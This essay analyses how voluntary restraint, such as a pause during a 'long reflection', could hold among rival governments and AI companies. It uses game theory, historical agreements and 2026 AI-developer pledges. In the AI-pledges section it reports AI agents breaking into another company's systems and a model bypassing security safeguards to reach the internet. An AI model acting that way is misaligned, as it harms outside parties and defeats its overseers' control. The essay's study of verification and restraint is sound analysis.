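Repetition does not guarantee restraint, even without a known end. The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004) that repetition turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose there is always a 50% chance of another year. Two governments that keep the truce can each expect 8 points in total, and two that always race can each expect 4. If one keeps the truce and the other always races, the first can expect 2 and the second 7. Keeping the truce is then better only for a government that is more than two-thirds confident that the other will keep it too.

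Repetition also sustains restraint only if the others can still retaliate. A lone racer that wins outright can go on collecting 5 points a year. Suppose a lone racer has a probability k of permanent victory and otherwise ends up in joint racing. Over a long future, it earns an average of 5k + 2(1 − k) points a year, compared with 4 for waiting. If k is above two-thirds, racing is better however patient the players are.

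Abraham and colleagues' model has a similar limit, because the game ends once somebody develops AGI. Countries can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and joint restraint brings better returns in the meantime than joint racing. The more likely AGI is to arrive in the next round, the less countries stand to lose from later retaliation.

MacAskill worries that progress might be fast enough for a country to leapfrog its rival before the rival finds out. His claim about repeated play is therefore most convincing for acts that are slow and visible. In one of his examples, the United States pledges to limit how much new power generation it builds each year, keeps the pledge, and China does the same. A few extra power stations would be hard to hide and would not give either country a decisive lead, so the other side could respond the next year. He adds that an economy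 doubling every six months would threaten whoever was in power, which gives leaders another reason to want a slower pace.

A launch of probes could be just as visible, but one successful launch might be enough, and nobody could retaliate against a group that had left with its probes.

One remedy is to divide a large act of trust into small ones. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes two people who each want to give money to a charity only if the other does. If they give in small instalments, each can test the other's good faith while risking little money. Governments could similarly open their launch sites or computing centres to one another a few at a time. This makes preparation for defection a repeated game, but it doesn't help if somebody can prepare in secret and finish in one step.

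### Reassuring those who would rather wait

Governments can fail to cooperate even if they are all content with things as they are. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), explained how a state that arms only to protect itself can make its neighbours less safe, and so lead them to arm as well. He argued that this is less likely when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones.

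Better defences help in the assurance game by raising a government's payoff for waiting while its rival races. If that payoff rises from 0 to 1 in the table, the confidence the government needs that its rival will wait falls from two-thirds to one half. If it rises above 2, waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the extra point makes no difference, because a government still gains just as much by racing against a rival that waits.

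The other condition would be hard to meet during a reflection. Fast spacecraft kept ready to intercept a defector's probes could also carry settlers, so a rival watching them being built might reasonably fear that they were meant for settlement. The rival might trust them more if they carried no replicators and an international crew controlled the launch.

False beliefs can also start a race between parties that all want to wait. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) disputes that a race to superintelligence is inevitable and argues that so far only Washington appears to be promoting it. If American planners wrongly believe that their rivals are racing, their own preparations to win could start the race.

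More information can also make disaster more likely, though. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with μ and e both equal to 1 have a 50% chance of disaster when neither knows its own capability. The chance rises to 67% if each team knows only its own capability, or if both also know each other's. A team that finds out it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. Governments in an assurance game therefore need evidence about one another's restraint, but might be safer not knowing exactly who is ahead.

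In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint requires a change in the payoffs. If the payoff for racing alone is 5, a penalty of 1.5 on every racer would reduce it to 3.5, and would reduce the payoff for joint racing to 0.5. Waiting would then be better for anyone at least 50% confident that the other side will wait. With a penalty above 2, waiting would be better whatever the other side did. A guaranteed share of the eventual settlement could have a similar effect. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to their survival. They prefer verification, which leaves the payoffs unchanged but lets each state see that the other is complying. Verification can solve an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it helps only if detection leads to an effective response.

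### A few committed racers

Real governments would probably differ, and some might race whatever the others did. Schliesser argues that MacAskill pays too little attention to people who deeply disagree with him about ends as well as means, and that they will predictably resist proposals they find repugnant. If he is right, the reflection itself may turn some potential participants into opponents.

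Suppose eleven governments could end the reflection, and each would wait if it were at least two-thirds confident that all ten others would. Each believes that every other government has an independent 5% chance of being committed to racing. The chance that none of the ten is committed is only about 60%, so every government races, even if all eleven would have preferred to wait. An outside observer could not distinguish this from a prisoner's dilemma.

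Better information would solve the problem if no actor were committed to racing. If one were, revealing this would make the others certain that waiting was hopeless. If neither threats nor offers could change its decision, the others would have to stop it by force or protect themselves so well that its defection no longer mattered.

An enforcer could reassure the others without being perfect. If each of the ten governments has a 10% chance of being a committed racer, there is only a 35% chance that none of them is, so nobody waits. If an enforcer can stop 70% of attempts, the chance that no attempt succeeds rises to 74%, which is enough to persuade the willing governments to wait. But in the other 26% of cases, someone would still end the reflection.

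## What do past restraint agreements show?

People have sometimes restrained themselves when nobody seemed to be forcing them to. In 1974 biologists put off some of their most promising experiments, and in 1958 three governments stopped testing nuclear bombs even though they hadn't signed a treaty. The table compares these pauses with four later cases. Its entries are rough, especially the numbers of actors.

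| Case | Who could break it | Gain from cheating | Detection | Penalty | Did one breach ruin its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Dozens of laboratories | A few months' lead in research | Easy once someone published | Disgrace, perhaps lost grants | No known breach |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Three governments, later four | Better warheads | Easy in the air, hard for small blasts underground | Rivals resume testing | It ended the pause, but a treaty followed |
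| Biological Weapons Convention, from 1975 | Dozens of governments | A weapon that rivals have given up | Very hard | Almost none | No |
| Restraint on editing human embryos for pregnancy | Hundreds of laboratories and clinics | Fame, and later profit | Hard before a birth | Prison in some countries | No |
| Montreal Protocol, from 1989 | Dozens of countries, thousands of firms | Cheaper chemicals | Good, but slow | Trade bans, national fines | No |
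| AI developers' pledges, 2026 | A few leading companies, with others close behind | A commercial or military lead | Hard inside a company | Mostly reputation | Not so far |

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they do not naturally have, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies inside bacteria. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules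 that were stricter for experiments likely to be more dangerous.

No breach of the pause came to light. Complying required little sacrifice, because the pause lasted only seven months and allowed most experiments to continue. The people who signed the letter were also among those most able to do the forbidden work. Anyone who broke the pause would have gained a short lead but could hardly have published the results without revealing the breach.

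The biologists did have a potential enforcer in the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of their research. In their letter, they asked the NIH's director to consider drawing up guidelines. In 1976 the NIH made safety rules a condition of its grants. That same year, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months.

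People complied less fully once they had more to gain. In 1977, during a race to clone the insulin gene, a team in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. In 1980 the physician Martin Cline treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the approval he needed at home, and he lost research grants for it. So the voluntary pause came before the commercial race, and penalties were in place by the time people had strong reasons to cheat.

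### Nuclear tests

In August 1958 the United States and Britain offered to stop nuclear testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union stopped too. Talks on a permanent ban were due to begin that day. The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November. President Eisenhower said that this freed the United States from its promise, but he still held off testing, and the Soviet Union did not test again during the pause. The pause lasted beyond its original year. It continued after France's first nuclear test in February 1960, since France had not promised to stop.

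At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It carried out more than fifty tests before the end of the year, including the largest man-made explosion ever set off. A series like that takes months to prepare, so preparations must have started while diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the first Soviet test. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

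The only penalty for resuming tests was that the others would resume too. That was enough for almost three years, until the Soviet Union decided that it needed the tests more than it needed its rivals' restraint. The others detected the breach at once, but by then the Soviet Union had secretly prepared and gained a head start.

The parties had also never agreed on exactly what they were giving up. During the pause, American scientists at Los Alamos carried out about 35 experiments in which a small amount of nuclear material fissioned, releasing less energy than a pound of TNT. The scientists did not count these as nuclear tests. People drafting a ban on lock-in would face similar arguments about preparations that stop just short of a forbidden act.

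Efforts to restrict testing continued after the breach ended the moratorium. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where they were harder to detect. The governments could try again because a nuclear test, though harmful, did not prevent anyone from stopping later. Retaliation also made some sense, since American tests helped restore the military balance. If someone launched probes to claim the nearby stars, a rival launch might protect the rival's share, but it would remove still more of the options people had been trying to keep open.

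### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, making and keeping biological weapons, but it provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and expanded its own weapons programme at about the same time. Biopreparat, officially a civilian research organisation, employed tens of thousands of people on work that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, which outside experts debated for years. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

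The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how a large violation can stay hidden for almost two decades if the equipment involved has legitimate uses. Fear probably also contributed to the violation. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too.

The United States voluntarily renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was any treaty. President Nixon's advisers thought nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent, and they did not want to show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The government expected to be safer if nobody had biological weapons. The Soviet leadership made the same promise but evidently valued the weapons more.

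The convention has survived and now has more than 180 members. Other countries were not forced to follow the Soviet Union in breaching it, because they had other ways to deter an attack, and the Soviet Union never used its stockpile in war. Luck also helped. In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a roof in Tokyo, but it had used a harmless vaccine strain.

Members spent years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories. Even a party that intends to comply may therefore refuse inspections that would reassure the others.

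### Edited embryos

Editing a human embryo and then using it to start a pregnancy changes every cell of the resulting child, who may pass the changes on. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to do this until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. The statement had no legal force.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Several American scientists had heard about his plans, and some advised him against them, but none objected publicly. Professional disapproval cannot deter someone who expects to be admired in the end, as He seems to have done.

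Other scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues. China later explicitly criminalised implanting edited embryos. In the United States, Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications for such trials since 2015, so nobody can legally begin one. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited implanting edited embryos.

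No further births have been reported, but we can't tell how much of this is due to restraint. The procedure is still risky, and parents who want to avoid a genetic disease can usually select a healthy embryo instead. Several American start-ups began working towards safer embryo editing in 2025, so the gain from defecting may be increasing.

He Jiankui's experiment broke a professional norm and wronged three children, for whom it was irreversible, but it removed almost no options for anyone else. The children's edited genes will be extremely rare in a population of eight billion, and humanity can still deliberate about whether to allow embryo editing.

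### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production, and later to end it almost completely. Every country has now joined the protocol.

The gain from cheating was modest for the richest countries. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits worth more than sixty times the cost, even if no other country made cuts. Chemical companies such as DuPont could also expect to sell the substitutes. A government with these incentives prefers restraint whatever other countries do.

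Poorer countries had less reason to join, since they wanted cheap refrigeration and had caused little of the damage. The protocol gave them two reasons to join. Members had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the agreement, and later to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators, so a country that stayed out could lose most of its export market for these goods. From 1991, a fund supported by rich countries also paid the extra costs of switching to substitutes, and China and India joined after they were promised this help.

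These incentives also worked on members that fell behind. Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties restricted where it could sell its CFCs and tied financial help to its progress, and it closed its remaining plants by the end of 2000.

The best test came from CFC-11, which makers of insulating foam had used for decades. Production should have ended everywhere by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported from atmospheric measurements that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. Other researchers traced roughly half the increase to eastern China, and investigators from a campaign group found foam factories there using the chemical because it was cheap. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

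The illegal emissions took about six years to detect. That was fast enough for the ozone layer, because they were less than a twentieth of emissions at their 1980s peak, and stopping them late still avoided most of the harm. Six years would be too slow for interstellar probes, which could reach the nearest star in less time. The Chinese government also couldn't have sent inspectors after the probes, as it did to the factories.

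### AI developers' pledges

The companies building the most advanced AI systems face more competition than the biologists of 1974 did. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company that promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do accepts the worst outcome in the race if they continue. The new condition protects Anthropic from that outcome, but it also means the company would not pause when rivals are close together and the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

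Yet the companies did slow down for short periods later that year. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and in August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He pointed out that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same. There was also no one to penalise a company that pulled ahead.

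On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Later that month OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models, after one of them bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

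The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Six companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more sympathetic to self-regulation and considers a voluntary commitment by the White House and leading companies a positive step in many ways. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dated targets the signatories accepted in December, none of which requires anyone to slow down. The signatories are to have an internal safety team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum internal standards and a board review by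 the end of January 2027.

On 30 November, Anthropic went further and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also began an experimental rule of waiting 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

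A six-week delay may be a real sacrifice. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's remark that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. The research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of progress on those tasks would previously have taken about three months.

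It is harder to judge how much the companies lose overall by slowing down. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the delay. It also cites the journalist Reed Albergotti, who argues that slowing down suits the companies because each more capable model costs far more than the last and investors want to see profits. If he is right, the companies have less to gain from racing than their rivalry suggests, but their restraint might end as soon as the finances changed.

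Outsiders also have trouble checking that a company has paused. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that only the company decides when its safety work is good enough. The blogger still believes that the schedule really changed. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The most credible evidence of a voluntary pause therefore came from a document subject to securities law.

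Independent evaluators inside the companies could provide better evidence, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised them employee-level access. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have not fully kept these promises, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. American negotiators objected to biological weapons inspections on similar grounds. OpenAI complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company says its September pause had a "real competitive cost". It plans to publish a measure of how well its models predict text, as a rough guide to their intelligence, but its chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate this measure in different ways.

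Amodei describes one informal penalty for carelessness, the loss of recruits. When someone chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Competition for staff might therefore reward caution, but only if recruits care about safety, and a company could satisfy them with visible practices while still racing on capabilities.

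Amodei does not think this pressure is enough. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants compulsory rules, like those for aircraft and medicines, because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public. His proposed law would impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors, and would let regulators block training that posed an unacceptable risk. He describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that OpenAI also wants shared standards, so that cautious companies do not fall behind. OpenAI has not said what should happen to companies that ignore those standards.

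Existing law may discourage companies from agreeing to wait. UA.News notes that a joint slowdown by competitors could count as illegal collusion, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. Companies may therefore need the government's permission before they can slow down together.

Chinese developers have not joined any of these arrangements. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety, but also to restrict China's access to advanced chips and foreign data centres. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with non-members, but any country could escape the restrictions by joining and accepting the same limits. China cannot escape export controls designed to preserve an American lead in this way, so the controls may slow Chinese companies without giving them a reason to agree to a pause.

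### Which restraint was really voluntary?

The American renunciation of biological weapons came closest to purely voluntary restraint between rivals. No treaty required it and nobody threatened to punish a refusal, but the government expected to be better off without the weapons. The DNA pause also began voluntarily, but its participants mostly depended on the same funder and expected official rules if they failed to regulate themselves. The test moratorium had no enforcer, but each side knew that the other would resume testing if it did.

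The Montreal Protocol, a more durable success, relied on trade penalties between states and on national governments to police their own factories. Restraint on embryo editing relied at first on professional norms, which failed to stop He Jiankui, and now relies more on criminal law and control of clinical trials. Much of this enforcement is easy to overlook because it uses ordinary institutions. A biologist who loses a grant or a factory owner who pays a fine may never see the penalty as part of a global regime.

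A legal ban did little by itself, though. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which was binding, while the biologists complied with the DNA pause, which was only a request. The biologists had less to gain by cheating and were more likely to be caught.

Such institutions are most useful against companies, laboratories and small groups that live under a government. They can do less when the government itself wants to defect, as the Soviet case shows. Trade penalties helped the Montreal Protocol because countries wanted to keep trading. They would not deter settlers who meant to leave Earth for good, and the Outer Space Treaty has the same weakness.

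### How far the comparison holds

Most of these arrangements survived violations because one violation was not fatal. Inspectors, scientists and diplomats could learn from it and tighten the rules, as China did when it clarified its law on embryo editing. A period of reflection threatened by an irreversible act would offer no such chance. The closest parallel would be a biological weapons ban under which the first secret programme was certain to infect everyone.

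The records are also far too short to show that restraint would last a century. Suppose a hundred laboratories could have done the experiments that Berg's letter discouraged. Their seven months without a breach would amount to about 58 years of restraint by a single laboratory. If each laboratory had a 5% chance of defecting per year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing no defection, so the record can't confidently rule out a yearly risk just under 5%. For a hundred independent actors to have a 90% chance of all holding out for a century, each one's yearly risk would have to be about one in 95,000, which is nearly 5,000 times lower than the lowest yearly risk the pause could confidently rule out.

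Six cases are too few to separate the effects of the five factors, and they are not a random sample. People remember the Montreal Protocol because it worked. They are less likely to remember the five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons that governments agreed to at The Hague in 1899. Several great powers declined to renew it in 1907, shortly before aircraft made bombing useful. A failed agreement would also look like a success if violations went undetected.

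Even widespread restraint may depend on unusual conditions, and none of the arrangements in the table has lasted sixty years. Assadi observes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he thinks this puts them at an economic disadvantage. Societies can afford such choices partly because most people now live far above subsistence. If growth reached its limits while populations kept rising, societies would have less wealth to spare for them. He adds that rapid technological change keeps altering which practices are advantageous, so competition has had little time to weed out the rest. If technology stopped changing, competition might slowly eliminate the societies that restrained themselves.

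## Could restraint hold without a world government?

The Montreal Protocol ended almost all production of CFCs without a world government. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical violence within a territory. A world government would hold that monopoly everywhere. Many weaker arrangements could prevent or punish some defections while countries kept their own armies. They deserve attention because an enforcer strong enough to stop every defector could also impose its own values on everyone forever.

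As Assadi describes it, the International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power, and withholds that help from any country it finds trying to build weapons in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Losing that help is a penalty, so the agency enforces restraint without being a government. Assadi thinks a body of this kind would become one if it could enforce its decisions directly.

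### Mutual monitoring

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin assumed that people who share a resource will ruin it unless a state manages it or divides it into private property and enforces the boundaries. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) collected cases in which users had solved the problem themselves. Assadi mentions farmers in Switzerland and Japan who have protected common land from overuse for centuries, and others in Spain and the Philippines who share scarce water.

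In Ostrom's account, the fishers of Alanya drew lots for fishing spots and then rotated. They needed no separate police, because a fisher whose turn it was at one of the best spots would certainly go there and find anyone who had taken it. The others supported him because they wanted the same protection when their turn came. They settled the few violations in the local coffeehouse. This was enforcement without a government, since a cheat had to leave the spot whether he agreed or not. The state was not entirely absent, though, as the fishers deposited the agreed list of spots with the mayor and the local gendarmes each year.

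Countries that agree to a period of reflection could station inspectors at one another's launch sites and computing centres. Suppose each inspecting country independently notices 70% of attempts to defect. Seven countries together would miss about one attempt in 4,600, and eight would miss about one in 15,000. With 5,000 capable actors, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of trying, eight would be enough to give the reflection a 90% chance of lasting a century, provided that somebody stopped every attempt the inspectors noticed. But inspectors are rarely independent, and an attempt hidden well enough to escape one country's inspectors would probably escape the others too.

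Ostrom's findings on penalties are harder to transfer. She found that long-lasting commons usually impose a small penalty for a first offence and larger ones for repeated offences, so that someone who lapses in a bad year can stay in the system. But someone who launches probes may offend only once. Graduated penalties could still work for the steps that come before a launch, such as refusing an inspection or building an undeclared factory. They would deter opportunists and reassure the fearful, but would do little against a government willing to expel the inspectors and accept the consequences.

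Ostrom's cases also give some support to Schliesser's hope that institutions can keep cultures diverse, since neighbouring communities kept different rules for centuries without one conquering the rest.

### Treaties carried out by machines

In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill suggests that two countries could enforce a treaty much as a dominant power could enforce a constitution. Each would build all its military and police AI systems to comply with the treaty and check that the other had done the same. If a government later decided to cheat, its own AI systems would not help it. MacAskill thinks both sides would probably want some such treaties, because they would avoid the waste of war and economic conflict.

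Inspectors would have to understand a neural network's weights well enough to predict what it would do if its government ordered it to break the treaty. They would also have to confirm that the machines ran the weights they had examined, that neither side had hidden other machines, and that later updates had changed nothing important. Better interpretability, which means working out from a network's internals what it is doing and why, would help mainly with predicting behavior. Nobody can yet read a large network's goals from its weights, though MacAskill expects future advances to make this possible, at least in principle.

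Assadi is more doubtful. If future AI systems resemble today's, he writes, they may find their code hardly easier to understand or modify than we find our brains. He thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favour transparency over deception. Inspection could also reveal too much. For example, the United States might not be able to prove it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without showing an enemy how to stop the retaliation. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might solve this problem. A country might use one to show that its robots obeyed the treaty while keeping the rest of their design secret, though nobody has done this for anything so complicated.

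How reliable the inspection must be depends on what the treaty forbids. If holding territory is much easier than taking it, a country that hid 1% of its robots could not conquer its neighbour, so a treaty against conquest could work even if inspection missed some robots. But one hidden launcher might be enough to defeat a treaty against launching probes, so the treaty machines would have to guard factories and launch sites as well as borders.

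Having machines uphold the treaty is still enforcement, because a government that consents when it signs cannot withdraw that consent later if it wants to cheat. The arrangement could stop zealots as well as opportunists, since the machines would respond the same way however sincere a violator was. It would apply only within the signatories' borders, unless they also sent the machines to act against outsiders. A mistaken treaty would be just as hard to escape as a good one, so the designers would need to build an end date into the machines' goals.

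### A share for everyone

A guaranteed share of the future would give people less reason to defect. The underlying idea is moral trade, which Ord's *Moral Trade* defines as an exchange after which people with different moral views each think the world is better or their obligations better satisfied. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a pleasant, recognisably human utopia, while a minority wants as much total welfare as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, each could get nearly everything it wanted. Groups might also share territory. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could build a society whose members were both blissful and wise.

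In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that rivals may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until the winner takes everything. The range of deals they would both accept depends on when they negotiate. The table shows the shares of all resources that the first group could receive with both groups still preferring the deal to a fight. In the middle column, value grows as the square root of resources. In the last column, it grows in proportion to resources, and fighting destroys a fifth of them.

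| First group's chance of winning a fight | Square root | In proportion, with a fifth destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25–75% | 40–60% |
| 70% | 49–91% | 56–76% |
| 90% | 81–99% | 72–92% |

At even odds, both groups would accept equal shares in either case. Once the first group has a 90% chance of winning, it will insist on at least 81% in the middle column, and the second group may have to settle for as little as 1%. If value is proportional to resources and fighting destroys nothing, no deal is better for both groups than a fight. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people who are not yet rich may be satisfied with goods they soon have enough of. After that, they may want ever more of something else and be harder to satisfy.

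Some people would reject any share. A group that believes nobody anywhere should worship another god would gain little from a galaxy of its own. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that followers of two religions devoted to different gods may have less to offer each other than either group has to offer an environmentalist, even though the two religions look more alike.

Threats are a further problem for a bargain over shares. In one example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she could threaten to mistreat animals unless he gave her some of his resources. On views that give suffering great weight, the harm might outweigh most of the good elsewhere even if Alice used only a small fraction of all resources to carry out such threats. The bargain might therefore need rules about what owners do inside their own territory, which would be much harder to inspect than a launch site.

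Promising a share makes restraint more attractive without enforcing it. But the promise itself may need enforcing, because if the group that made it becomes dominant before the reflection ends, it can keep everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, but these would need the same kind of verification as a treaty carried out by machines.

### Christiano's alternative to a pause

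The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that people could easily stop competing while they reflect, because they would have to halt both war and any economic development that might give someone an advantage later. He proposes instead that people deliberate while AI systems compete on their behalf.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have an AI system that does what its owner intends. The systems earn money, defend their owners and, if necessary, fight wars. Alice and Bob can spend decades working out what they want without falling behind, because they no longer contribute much to the competition themselves. Once they decide, they tell their systems how to use whatever the systems have acquired. A complete pause is the special case in which Alice and Bob finish deliberating before the competition starts.

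The plan would help with people who race only because they fear being left behind. It needs no enforcer as long as each system can protect its owner. But Christiano sees several ways competition could return. Alice and Bob have to talk to each other to reflect well, and either could use the conversation to manipulate the other. Their bargaining positions would also change while they talked. At the start, neither knows who will become more powerful, so both might promise to treat the loser with respect. If they deliberate slowly while their machines compete quickly, they will learn who has won before they agree on anything. Christiano suggests, among other remedies, that they promise not to look at the result until they have reached a better agreement, though he admits this is strange.

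Competition also corrects some mistakes, because a community with terrible habits of thought normally loses influence to others that understand the world better. If its machines protected its wealth anyway, it might spend enormous resources on projects that nobody really liked. Christiano guesses that humanity will lose about 10% of the future's potential value through errors of deliberation that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through errors that are harder to avoid. Wei Dai, who has debated the proposal with him, thinks the loss could easily be more than half.

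The plan still needs some bans, because the competing machines might launch probes to claim stars for their owners. Christiano expects strong global coordination before anyone settles space. He also favours restricting some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible, so that people don't lock in views they have not thought through.

### Commitments that expire

Thomas Jefferson used mortality tables to argue that every law should lapse after 19 years. In his 1789 letter to James Madison, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about that period, leaving a new majority under laws it had never chosen. If people stopped ageing and one adult in a thousand died each year, half would still be alive after 692 years.

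Jefferson did not think the power to repeal a law was an adequate substitute for an expiry date, because factions and bribery could prevent a majority from using it. With an expiry date, a law's supporters have to find the votes to keep it, rather than its opponents having to find the votes to repeal it. In the assembly of 300 delegates that needs 200 votes for a major decision, 101 delegates can prevent the repeal of a permanent ban on launches forever. If the ban lapses unless 200 delegates renew it, 101 can end it. If renewal takes a simple majority of 151, a bloc of 101 can neither keep the ban nor end it alone.

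Madison replied that an approaching expiry date would set off violent struggles between people who wanted the old laws back and people who didn't. This problem might be worse for a reflection, since everyone able to launch would have reason to be ready on the day the ban ended. The assembly could reduce the danger by voting years in advance on whether to renew the ban, and by continuing inspections after it lapsed.

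In his Forethought essay on improving the future, MacAskill suggests that a law could also expire after a certain amount of computation. If AI advisers did a century's thinking in a year, people would reconsider the law much sooner than if it expired on a fixed date. He thinks temporary commitments especially suit questions nobody can answer yet, such as what rights to give AI systems or who should own resources in space.

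MacAskill's main precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave Comsat, the American participant, about 61% of the votes. He says their temporary nature helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations on a permanent settlement began in 1969, and the settlement took effect in 1973, limiting each member to 40% of the votes. The founders had hoped to replace the interim agreements by 1970, but the satellites kept working because those agreements stayed in force until the new ones were ready.

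### From one month to as long as it takes

*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) applies the same idea to the reflection itself. The country leading in AI might pause its most advanced development for one month, which it could perhaps do alone without losing its lead. Its leaders might then decide they needed another month, and later several more. They would make each decision with more information and better AI advice than anyone has now.

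MacAskill also imagines a convention of all countries, given one month to write a constitution for a world with AGI. The delegates could adopt a temporary one for a year and then renegotiate. The process might finish within months, or take thousands of years if people insisted on doing all the thinking themselves. He sees this as a benign counterpart of lock-in escape velocity, because a little reflection might convince people they needed more.

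A renewable pause would have to have longer and longer terms to produce a long reflection. If a one-month pause had a 90% chance of being renewed each month, it would last ten months on average. If each term were instead twice as long as the last, ten terms would cover 85 years and require nine renewals. With the same 90% chance at each renewal, the pause would have a 39% chance of lasting that long.

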